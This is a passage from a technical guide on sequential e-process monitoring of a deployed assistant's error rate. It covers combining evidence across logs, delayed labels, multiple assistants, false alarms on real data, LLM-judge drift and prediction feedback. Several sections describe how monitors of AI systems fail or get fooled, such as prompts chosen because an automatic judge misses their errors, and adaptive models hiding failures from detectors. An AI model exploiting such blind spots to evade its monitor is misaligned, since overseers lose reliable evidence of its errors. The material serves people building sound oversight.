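Suppose the assistant also serves a second country, where a contractor labels another 400 answers a day but sends the operator only the midnight count. The operator has an e-process M from the home query log and an e-process N from the contractor's totals, and wants one verdict on the claim that every answer in both countries is within the 2% limit.

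Choe and Ramdas propose lifting N and then averaging it with M, which they call "adjust-then-combine". This always gives a valid figure, but it weakens the evidence far more than the alternatives do. The operator should therefore go through these cases in order and stop at the first that applies:

| Situation | What to do | Value at which N alone raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor can send every label | Make all the bets in one query log and average them | 40 |
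| The operator only needs an alarm | Split the 5% between the two logs | 40 |
| Someone must be able to report the evidence at any moment | Lift N, then average | about 2,440 |
| The report can wait until midnight | Average the midnight figures | 40 |

The last column assumes equal shares for the two logs and almost no evidence from the home country. If the second country has 12 errors every day (an error rate of 3%), N reaches 40 after 12 days and 2,440 after 25 days.

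### Making every bet in one query log

If the contractor sends each label as it arrives, all the bets can use the same record, and their average is an e-process without any adjustment. The bets can differ widely. For example, one sceptic might bet on an error rate of 3%, another on 4%, and a third only on billing questions. If the true error rate is 4%, the bet on 4% needs at most about 90 extra labels when the money is split equally between two sceptics.

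A more complicated rule for combining the e-values would gain little over the plain average. Suppose a rule treats all the e-values alike and stays valid however they depend on one another. *E-values* (2019) shows that whenever such a rule returns more than 1, the plain average returns at least as much.

### Splitting the false-alarm budget

An operator who only needs an alarm can raise it when either M or N reaches 40. If the claim is true, each has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. N needs no lifting, because reading the home log cannot change whether N ever reaches 40. The 5% can also be split unequally. For example, allotting 4% to the home log and 1% to the contractor's gives thresholds of 25 and 100.

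For an alarm, the split is almost always better than the lifted average. If N has never reached 40, the mixture adjuster lifts it to less than 2.6, so the lifted average can raise the alarm before the split only when M is between 37.4 and 40.

The split is a lifted average whose adjuster uses its whole budget at a single level, 40. The average of M and the adjusted figure reaches 20 exactly when M or N has reached 40.

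The drawback is that the split ignores agreement between the logs. If M and N both stand at 30, there is no alarm.

### Lifting and averaging

The lifted figure is ½M + ½A(N*), where N* is the largest value N has reached and A is the adjuster. If M is 6 and N* is 100, the mixture adjuster gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 4.45 = 5.2. The operator can report this figure at any time, whatever they have already read in either log. If the home country also had only session or daily totals, the operator would have to lift both figures before averaging them.

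The same operator can use both methods, the split for the alarm and the lifted average for reports. The reports don't use up any of the 5%, as long as nobody treats a reported value of 20 as a second alarm.

Choe and Ramdas tested the method on sequences of zeros and ones by averaging their universal-inference e-process with a lifted conformal test martingale. The two detect different departures from randomness. The e-process detects whether an entry depends on the entry before it, while the martingale detects changes in the probability of a one.

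The simulations used 1,000 sequences of 2,500 entries for each kind of departure. When each entry depended on the one before, only the universal-inference process grew, and the combined figure rose to about half its value. In the other simulation, the chance that an entry was 1 fell from 50% to 20% for 100 steps and then returned to 50%. Here only the martingale grew, reaching about 10,000, and the combined figure rose to about 100. The martingale then declined, while the combined figure stayed at about the level it had reached.

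In their power study, the largest gap was between 65% for the lifted average and 84% for the plain average, which has no guarantee. With only 100 runs per setting, the true gap could plausibly be from 7 to 31 points. The two averages hardly differed when the departure was dependence between neighbouring entries, because the universal-inference process needs no adjuster.

The study did not include a split budget, which would probably have recovered most of the lost power. At the 10% level, the martingale alone had to reach about 340 to trigger the lifted average with the zero adjuster, but only 20 to trigger the plain average. A split budget also has a threshold of 20.

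Choe and Ramdas then applied the combined figure to daily returns from 2019 to 2023 for the S&P 500, Amazon, Nike and the dollar–yuan exchange rate. They counted a day as volatile if the size of its return exceeded the 80th percentile for 2018, and tested whether volatile days occurred at random. For the S&P 500 and Nike, the universal-inference process grew faster around March 2020, when volatile days clustered. In the first half of 2022 it declined while the lifted martingale grew, which suggests that the frequency of volatile days changed. For the exchange rate, the lifted martingale grew faster in 2023. The combined figure grew in each of these periods.

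Nobody knows the true process behind market returns, so this study cannot show how often such alarms are right. But an analyst who used only one of the two tests would have missed evidence in some of these periods.

### Waiting until midnight

If the report can wait until midnight, the operator can average M and N without adjusting either, provided N's bets are fair to someone who has read both logs. They are fair if every answer, in either country, has at most a 2% chance of being wrong given all earlier answers from both countries.

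At midnight, the plain average raises the alarm whenever the split does, and it can also raise it when M and N are both moderately high. If both are 25, for example, the average raises the alarm and the split does not. During the day, the average has no guarantee because N is out of date.

Suppose the claim about the second country limits only its average daily total, given its own earlier totals. Then N's bets may not be fair in this sense, so the operator has to use the split or the lifted average.

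### Why the weights come first

If an operator always gives all the weight to the larger figure, the alarm goes off as soon as either figure reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm can be close to 10%.

Changing the weights partway through has a similar effect. Suppose two sceptics bet in the same query log with half the money each, and their figures are 4 and 1, so the total is 2.5. If the operator then gives the first sceptic 90% of the weight and recalculates from the start, the total rises to 3.7, although neither sceptic has won any more money.

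The operator can instead divide the existing 2.5 differently, giving 2.25 to the first sceptic's future bets and 0.25 to the second's. This is valid because the operator moves the money before the next results are known. A lifted figure cannot be divided this way because it is not the wealth of a bettor who could keep betting with it.

### Averaging or multiplying

Averaging the two figures is valid no matter how they depend on each other, but multiplying them is valid only if the second has an expected value of at most 1 given everything used to compute the first.

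Evidence from successive months meets this condition if each month's bets are fair to someone who knows the earlier months. Two figures from the same 400 answers do not meet it, because the first largely determines the second.

Separate traffic meets the condition if the two streams are independent. It also meets it at midnight if the 2% limit holds for each answer conditional on all earlier answers in both countries, because the product is then the wealth of one sceptic who bets on all 800 answers.

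A shared cause can break the condition under a weaker claim. Suppose the claim is that each country averages at most 8 errors a day, and the sceptics bet once a day with the factor 1 + 0.12(k − 8), where k is the number of errors. Both countries use the same search index, which fails on half of all days, chosen at random. Each country has 16 errors on those days and none on the others. Each sceptic's factor is 1.96 when the index fails and 0.04 when it doesn't, which averages 1, but the product of the two factors averages 1.92.

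Where both are valid, the better choice depends on whether the countries fail together. The table gives the days until the alarm when each country has exactly its expected number of errors every day and the sceptics bet on 4%:

| Combined figure | Both countries at 3% | One at 3%, the other at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Product of M and N | 5 | never |
| Average of M and N | 10 | 12 |
| Average of M, N and their product | 7 | 13 |

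The product does badly when only one country fails, because losing bets in the other country cancel the gains from the failing one. An operator who doesn't know whether one or both countries will fail can use the last row, which is never far behind the better of the other two.

### Labels that arrive late

Some labels take days to arrive. Suppose an answer counts as wrong if the customer comes back with the same problem, so the labels for Monday's answers are complete only on Thursday morning. The delay doesn't invalidate the test if the claim limits each answer's chance of error given whether every earlier answer was right or wrong, including those not yet labelled. The sceptic then multiplies her factors as usual and gets the results three days late.

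The difficulty arises when a weaker claim limits the chance of error given only what was known when the assistant answered. Claims about forecasts made several days ahead are usually of this kind. One outdated help page could make the answers from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all wrong without making the claim false. If the factors for those three days are all 2 or all 0, with equal probability, each averages 1 but their product averages 4.

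*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* solves this with several sceptics. If labels take h days to arrive, there are h sceptics, and each bets only every h-th day. With h = 3, one bets on days 1, 4 and 7, another on days 2, 5 and 8, and the third on days 3, 6 and 9, so each knows the result of her last bet before she places the next. The combined figure is their average wealth. Evidence builds up more slowly because each sceptic makes fewer bets. Three consecutive days with 16 errors each would multiply a single sceptic's wealth by about 13,600, but they multiply each of the three sceptics' wealth by only 24.

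The operator cannot raise the alarm as soon as this average reaches 20, because the average is valid only after a wait of h − 1 days. As *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* explains, each sceptic's wealth is a test martingale only in her own record, which updates every h days. The average need not be a test martingale in the full record, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly.

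The operator has four ways to get a valid alarm. The table shows what value the sceptics must reach at the 5% level, both when all of them do equally well and when only one makes money:

| Method | h = 3, all alike | h = 3, only one | h = 12, all alike | h = 12, only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to stop, wait h − 1 days, check once whether the average is at least 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 240 |
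| Average the running maxima and divide by e × ln h | 60 | 180 | 135 | 1,600 |
| Split the budget equally | 60 | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Lift each figure with the mixture adjuster, then average | 947 | 4,100 | 947 | 24,000 |

Waiting has the lowest thresholds, but the guarantee covers only one attempt by the operator, even if the average has fallen below 20 by the end of the wait.

Dividing by e × ln h, where e is about 2.718, comes from a rule for merging p-values. Each sceptic's running maximum gives a p-process, which is valid in the full record without adjustment. The rule multiplies the harmonic mean of these p-values by e × ln h. If the model goes wrong and stays wrong, all the sceptics tend to do well, and the rule then needs much less evidence than the split for h = 12, but almost as much for h = 3.

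The inflation paper states the rule for every h above 1, but *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) proves the constant only for more than two p-values. For two, the constant would be 1.88, which is too small. It puts the threshold for the average of the inverse p-values at 37.7. Suppose one p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other is 5.3% minus the first when the first is below 5.3%, and equal to the first otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but the average of their inverses exceeds 37.7 whenever the first is below 5.3%, which happens with probability 5.3% instead of the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

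With two p-values the constant has to be 2, which raises the threshold to 40. The split is then never slower than averaging the maxima, since two maxima can average 40 only if at least one has reached 40. The inflation paper's results are unaffected, because it forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, not 2.

The factor e × ln h is larger than necessary for three or more p-values. The exact constants in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) come to about 2.75 for three p-values and 4.8 for twelve. Using them lowers the thresholds in the table from 60 to 55 for three p-values and from 135 to 96 for twelve.

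An operator who has to report the evidence at any moment needs an e-process, so only the lifted average in the last row is suitable. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* earlier obtained an e-process by converting the merged p-value back into an e-value. Choe and Ramdas show that this is wasteful because it in effect incurs the conversion loss twice. If three sceptics have all peaked at 1,000, the older method gives 9.7 with the mixture adjuster and the lifted average gives 20.8. In their simulation with h = 3, the lifted average was always larger by a roughly constant factor.

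### Moving the query-level evidence to the daily record

Choe and Ramdas also suggest an alternative to lifting N. Suppose M comes from an assistant's query log and N from the same assistant's daily totals, and N is valid only for someone who sees the totals. At each midnight, the operator can replace M with its average over all the query logs that fit the totals so far, written E[M | 𝒢], where 𝒢 is the daily record. The result is an e-process for the daily record, so the operator can average it with N without an adjuster.

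An alarm raised when this average reaches 20 keeps its guarantee even if someone reads the query log. Two figures of 25 are enough to raise it, but would not be enough under the split. However, the reported value is valid only if the decision to report it depends solely on the totals.

The main obstacle is calculating the average. This is easy if the answers are independent and the error rate is constant, because every ordering of a day's errors is then equally likely. Suppose a sceptic bets on an error rate of 4% for only the first 200 answers of a day with 16 errors. If 8 of the errors fall among those answers, her wealth is 4.9. Her average wealth over all orderings of the 16 errors is about 13.

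The per-query limit also allows the error rate to vary, provided it never exceeds 2%. If the assistant never erred in the morning and erred at 2% in the afternoon, all 16 errors would come after the sceptic had stopped betting, leaving her with 0.016. The average therefore depends on which version of the claim is true, so the operator can no longer calculate a single figure.

The problem does not arise if the coarse record is a sufficient statistic at every moment, which is the condition de Roos and colleagues set for e-processes. The condition also matters for power, because a sceptic who profits from errors coming in runs loses that advantage when the operator averages over all orderings.

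### Many assistants and one stopping rule

An operator with 20 assistants can use e-BH to list those that have broken their limits, with a false discovery rate of at most 5%. The operator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest g for which the g-th e-value is at least 20/(g × 0.05), or 400/g, and lists the first g assistants.

A single assistant therefore needs an e-value of at least 400 to be flagged, but two need only 200 each and four need 100 each. If the largest e-values are 230, 210, 150 and 90, the procedure flags three assistants, because the third e-value, 150, is above 400/3 (about 133) and the fourth, 90, is below 100.

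Wang and colleagues study the case where the operator repeats this every day and stops by a rule that uses all the logs, such as stopping when the list has three names. The e-values need no adjustment if the 20 logs are independent, or if each assistant's limit holds given everything recorded so far in all the logs. The second condition may fail when a provider's update reaches one assistant a day before the others, because the first assistant's log then helps to predict errors in the rest.

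If the operator cannot rule this out, there are two remedies. The first is to lift every e-process, which restores the guarantee, but with the mixture adjuster a single assistant's e-process must then reach about 46,000 instead of 400. The second is to use different adjusters for different assistants, such as a more generous one for an assistant that handles medical questions than for one that recommends films. Wang and colleagues require only that the adjusters average to a valid one.

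The other remedy is faster if the operator needs only the names of the flagged assistants. Without lifting, the false discovery rate can be up to 3.6 times its limit, so running e-BH at 5%/3.6, or 1.4%, keeps the rate within 5%. To be flagged on its own, an assistant then needs an e-value of about 1,440. An assistant with 16 errors a day reaches that in three days, compared with four for the lifted version and two when no adjustment is needed.

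The list can also change when the operator launches another assistant. With 21 assistants, one needs an e-value of 420 instead of 400 to be listed on its own, so an assistant with 410 would drop off the list even though its own log had not changed. De Heide studies how to combine evidence when new claims keep arriving. For a broad class of rules that use only the current e-values, the operator can avoid such reversals only by fixing the weights for all present and future claims in one sequence with a finite sum. If the number of assistants is unlimited, they cannot all have equal weights, and later ones will generally need more evidence.

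An assistant can also drop off the list because its own evidence declines. De Heide shows that using adjusted running maxima prevents this, because they never fall. These maxima are better suited to keeping a permanent record of which assistants have broken their limits than to listing which ones need repair.

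## False alarms and missed failures in real deployments

If the null hypothesis is true and the operator follows the rules fixed at the start, the chance that the e-process ever reaches an alarm threshold of 20 is at most 5%. In a real deployment, the null hypothesis can be false even though the model has not become worse, and the rules can change without anyone noticing. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor that worked well on artificial data but raised an alarm in every run on real data.

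### An alarm in every run

The monitor was applied to forecasts of five real series, including weather readings, road traffic and electricity use. Three pretrained models forecast the next 96 steps of each series, and their forecasts were corrected by a *Kalman filter*, which adjusts a running estimate after every observation. A conformal test martingale bet on the filter's errors, using each error score's rank among the previous 250. Whenever the martingale's wealth reached 20, the system made the filter adapt faster for 50 steps and reset the wealth to 1.

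Han and Qu first gave the monitor independent random scores, which are exchangeable, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then replayed the real series without adding any faults. They ran each series with every combination of three forecasting models, three versions of the system and three random seeds, for 135 runs in total. Every run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable, the textbook version of the test would have raised an alarm in no more than about 7 of the 135 runs on average.

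The alarms also did damage on the weather series, where a short burst of large errors set off one alarm after another and the system's response made the errors worse. With one forecasting model, the final average error was 0.36 without the monitor and between 2.6 and 3.1 with it. With the other two models, the error grew so large that all six runs were cut short. Most of the harm came from quadrupling the filter's uncertainty after each alarm, which made the filter follow the latest observations too closely.

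### Where the dependence came from

A follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, traced the alarms to several causes, including overlap between forecasts. The system made a new 96-step forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In the simplest case, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is about 0.99 for consecutive forecasts.

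A high score is therefore usually followed by more high scores, and this monitor's wealth grows during the run. Five p-values of 0.05 in a row take it from 1 to about 36. For independent p-values, the chance of five in a row at 0.05 or lower is about 3 in 10 million.

The researchers confirmed this with simulated data in which nothing changed. The textbook martingale reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had its own random noise, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared their noise, as overlapping ones do.

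The second cause was the filter's estimate of the normal noise level. The system divided each error by this estimate, and while the estimate was still settling, the scores rose gradually and looked like drift. In a simulation without drift, all eleven versions that kept learning the noise level raised an alarm in all 60 runs, while eight that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3 runs. A longer warm-up before monitoring also stopped these alarms, but fixing the noise level made no difference on the real series.

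The real series also have their own dependence. When the researchers fixed the noise scale beforehand, the martingale passed 20 in all 45 runs on the original models' errors, with no filter applied.

Raising the threshold to 100 million hardly helped, since the monitor still raised an alarm in at least 87 of 90 runs. Using only every 96th score, so that forecasts no longer overlapped, cut the share of sequences that reached 20 from 63–67% to 3–4%. This method comes without a guarantee, however, because real observations can depend on one another over longer periods.

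### Why Ville's inequality still holds

Ville's inequality applies only when the null hypothesis is true, and the null hypothesis here, that the scores were exchangeable, was false on the real series. The system treated each alarm as a sign of harmful drift, but rejecting exchangeability does not by itself show harmful drift. The monitor's sliding window also departed from the textbook method, so the monitor had no proven bound. The textbook version reached 20 in all 180 runs on the saved scores, so the window did not cause the alarms.

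The assistant's test of the per-query limit does not need exchangeability. However, if the operator has promised something weaker than that limit, errors that cluster in sessions can cause false alarms.

False-alarm claims also need care when a monitor compares live data with a fixed sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a martingale to monitor classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It presents its low false-alarm rate as an empirical result for the periods tested, because it does not prove that the bets stay fair when every new score is compared with the same reference set. If that set contains, by chance, unusually low scores, every later p-value is slightly too small.

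### Controls and traces

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys an anytime-valid monitor also publish the number of alarms on clean data and a *null-calibration control*. The control runs the actual monitoring software, for as long as the deployment will last, on data for which the null hypothesis is true. Their own experiments show how different inputs help to locate a fault:

| Input | Runs with an alarm | What it tests |
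|---|---|---|
| Independent random scores | 0 or 1 of 60 | the monitor's own calculations |
| Artificial data without drift, sent through the whole system | 60 of 60 | whether the system makes its own scores dependent |
| Real series with no added faults | 135 of 135 | whether the assumptions suit the real data |

Sixty runs can reveal a gross failure but can't confirm a 5% limit, because one alarm in 60 is compatible with a true alarm rate of almost 8%. The assistant's operator could simulate 1,000 deployments in which 2% of labels are wrong and process the simulated labels with the same software as the real ones, including the steps that remove duplicates and fill in missing days. More than about 60 alarms would point to a fault.

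A *mechanism trace* is a step-by-step record of what the monitor and the model did around an alarm. In the weather example, the trace showed new alarms every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the response near full strength until the worst error occurred. It also showed that the system had switched off its protection against isolated spikes while responding to drift. The assistant's trace would record each label, bet, wealth value and software version. It could show, for example, that wealth jumped from 1 to 24 because an import job had entered one wrong answer several times.

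A monitor can also miss a failure because the model adapts to it. *The Premise Is the Problem* added a lasting change to the series being forecast and ran a change detector for 960 steps. The detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when applied to the original models' errors, but in none when applied to the errors of an adaptive filter that corrected their forecasts. With realistic delays in feedback, the filter did worse than the original models in 29 of 30 comparisons, so the lack of alarms did not mean its forecasts were good. An operator whose model keeps learning can run a frozen copy on a sample of queries and monitor both.

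### Has the assistant changed, or its judge?

When a language model judges an assistant's answers, the scores can drop because the assistant got worse or because the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* distinguishes these causes with an *anchor set* of 200 answers that people scored before monitoring began. Once every five live answers, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. An e-process accumulates evidence that the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has changed from its original value. Since the anchors and their human scores stay fixed, only a change in the judge can change that gap.

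A second e-process tests whether the quality of live answers has fallen. It scores every answer with a cheap judge and corrects those scores using a stronger judge's scores on a random 30% of answers. Each e-process has its own false-alarm limit of 10%, so when nothing has changed, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20%. The anchor process divides its 10% among bets on each scoring criterion in both directions. With five criteria there are ten bets, and one of them has to reach 100 to raise an alarm.

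The procedure attributes the problem to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or within a set number of answers after it. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the assistant.

The experiments used human-rated assistant answers and human-rated summaries of Reddit posts, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items per setting. Each stream changed after the first 300 items. In one real change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and scored most criteria slightly higher. The anchors detected the change in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, typically after 500 to 550 items. The change was never wrongly attributed to the assistant, but this was an easy test, because the quality process reacts only to falling scores.

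The harder test kept the same judge but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. When the anchor alarm could come up to 50 items late, the method wrongly blamed the assistant in 10 of 60 streams of answers and 3 of 60 streams of summaries. Allowing a delay of up to 300 items reduced these counts to 3 and 0. Evidence from the anchors also has to accumulate quickly. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 items, the method wrongly blamed the assistant in 48 of 60 streams of answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries.

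*Who Drifted* also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at every new score, which the paper describes as the industry default. The other was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 streams without drift. In each cell, the first figure is for assistant answers and the second for summaries:

| Method | False alarms without drift | Detected the more lenient judge | Detected the stricter prompt |
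|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 and 10 of the 60 streams. It detected the change in all the others, and faster than the e-process did. But it also raised false alarms in three quarters of the streams without drift, which gives an operator little reason to believe any of its alarms.

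The method has several limits:

- If the judge and the assistant change together, the verdict is that the judge changed, so the operator has to check the assistant again once the judge is fixed.
- The anchors combine all topics, so they are slow to reveal a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions.
- If the operator's idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores are no longer the right standard.
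- The proof treats the original gap as exactly known. A judge that scores the same answer differently each time makes it an estimate, and over a long deployment a small error in it could cause a false alarm.

The quality process also missed 19 of 60 real declines for answers and 4 of 60 for summaries. The whole set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

Small changes to a judge's setup can matter as much as a new model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of software that writes medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

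Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and swapped the judges. On one test set, a larger version of one judge was right 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the smaller version, while switching between successive releases of another model made no reliable difference. In one experiment, the software recorded a win for the first answer whenever it could not read the judge's opening verdict, without logging how often this happened. If an operator's software counted unreadable verdicts as "right" and an update made half of all verdicts unreadable, an assistant with a 4% error rate would appear to be at its 2% limit.

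### When predictions change the outcome

A model's predictions can change the outcomes that the operator later uses to judge it, which researchers call *performativity*. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and may book a follow-up appointment, which can keep the patient from returning.

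Suppose the algorithm flags 100 patients. Without an appointment, 50 of them have a 70% chance of returning and the other 50 have a 30% chance, so half of the flagged patients would return on average. Clinicians book appointments for 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others. Among the 50 patients without appointments, 7 + 12 = 19 return on average, or 38%. A monitor that tests whether the return rate is at least 45% would eventually raise an alarm even though the algorithm is as accurate as before.

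The hospital can correct the figure by weighting patients, just as an operator weights labels when reviewers check some answers more often than others. One in five of the sicker patients had no appointment, so each patient in that fifth counts as 5. Four in five of the other patients had no appointment, so each of those counts as 1.25. The estimate is then the correct 7 × 5 + 12 × 1.25 = 50 returns per 100 patients.

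The weights are known exactly if the hospital assigns appointments at random with chosen probabilities. Otherwise the hospital has to estimate them and assume that its records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes. Nobody can verify that assumption. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going without an appointment. This condition is less likely to hold as the algorithm improves, because clinicians then follow it more closely.

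Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods on simulated patients whose risk rose partway through. A monitor that ignored the feedback was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because its figure had already dropped when the algorithm went live. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for feedback, the most powerful checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no weights, but it can also raise an alarm if the algorithm was badly calibrated from the start.

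Predictions can also determine which cases get a label. The scan classifier, for example, misses 8 of every 100 tumours. If doctors order biopsies for all 92 patients it flags correctly but for only one of the 8 it misses, the records show 1 miss in 93 confirmed tumours, or 1.1%. If the true miss rate doubled to 16%, the records would show about 2 misses in 86, or 2.3%, and a monitor with an 8% limit would not raise an alarm.

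Later work looks for ways to measure the feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that these are hard to arrange in medicine. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test for feedback before a model goes live by assigning positive and negative predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome occurs with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, they estimate that each group needs about

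3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

cases at the 5% level. That is about 440 per group for rates of 20% and 15%, and about 12,000 for 20% and 19%. With groups of this size, the test detects the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance takes roughly twice as many cases. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, so it could miss an effect that helps some people and harms others.

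*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that deployed models, including language-model systems that keep improving themselves, shape the data used to retrain them, and that the retrained models can then shift the data again.

An automatic judge can create a similar loop. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that when a team keeps whichever prompt the judge scores highest, the team favours prompts whose errors the judge misses. Suppose the assistant makes 400 errors in 10,000 answers and the judge catches 300. After trying many prompts, the team picks one that produces 300 errors, of which the judge catches only 50. The judge's error count has fallen from 300 to 50, but the true error rate has only fallen from 4% to 3% and is still over the limit.

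People therefore have to review a random sample that includes answers the judge passed. Fixed anchors cannot replace these reviews because they stay the same when customers' questions change. If the judge also blocks answers, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of the blocked ones too.

### Finding the fault

Some faults come from the operator's own records and decisions. If a contractor reports 16 errors for Monday and changes the figure to 9 on Wednesday without notice, Monday's factor drops from 24 to 0.16, and Monday's alarm looks like an arithmetic mistake. Corrections made on a fixed schedule do no harm if the sceptic waits for the final totals. One-sided corrections can hide a failure. If the contractor rechecks only the errors on bad days and strikes out a quarter of them as debatable, a day with 16 errors becomes a day with 12, and the bet on 4% takes ten such days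 to raise the alarm instead of one.

Tuning the bets to the monitored data causes false alarms. Suppose the operator recalculates the evidence every night, using whichever constant bet would have earned the most since launch. The evidence then reaches 20 once the error count is about 2.4 standard deviations above the count expected at the 2% limit. As with the ordinary test repeated every morning, an assistant that errs at exactly 2% is certain to reach that point eventually.

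Changing the alarm rule midway has a similar effect. An operator who is willing to lower the threshold from 20 to 10 whenever the evidence reaches 10 has a false-alarm limit of 10%, not 5%. An operator who resets the wealth to 1 each month and keeps the threshold at 20 can have up to a 46% chance of a false alarm in a year. To keep the overall limit at 5% despite restarts, the operator has to divide that 5% among them in advance.

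| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on clean data, with long runs of similar scores | Dependent data, such as overlapping forecasts or repeated questions | Feed the monitor independent scores, then use only observations that do not overlap |
| Alarms soon after each start, followed by quiet | The system is still estimating what is normal | Lengthen the warm-up and repeat the run on data without drift |
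| Measured errors fall while complaints rise | Selective labelling | Review a random sample of all answers, including those that nobody flagged |
| Scores jump overnight while the questions stay the same | A changed prompt, model version or judge | Compare version logs, put a fixed set of questions to the assistant and have the judge score the anchors again |
| Accuracy shifts once staff start acting on predictions | Feedback from the model to the outcomes | Compare with a random group whose care ignores the prediction |
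| Recalculated evidence differs from the figure in the incident file | Silently revised daily totals | Keep every version of each total with its date, and recalculate from the first version |
| Evidence looks much stronger in hindsight than it did live | Bets tuned on the monitored data | Confirm that the log stored each bet before its label, and run the same tuning on simulated labels at 2% |
| An alarm comes, or stops, just after someone edits the settings | An alarm rule changed midway | Apply the rule saved at launch to the whole record |
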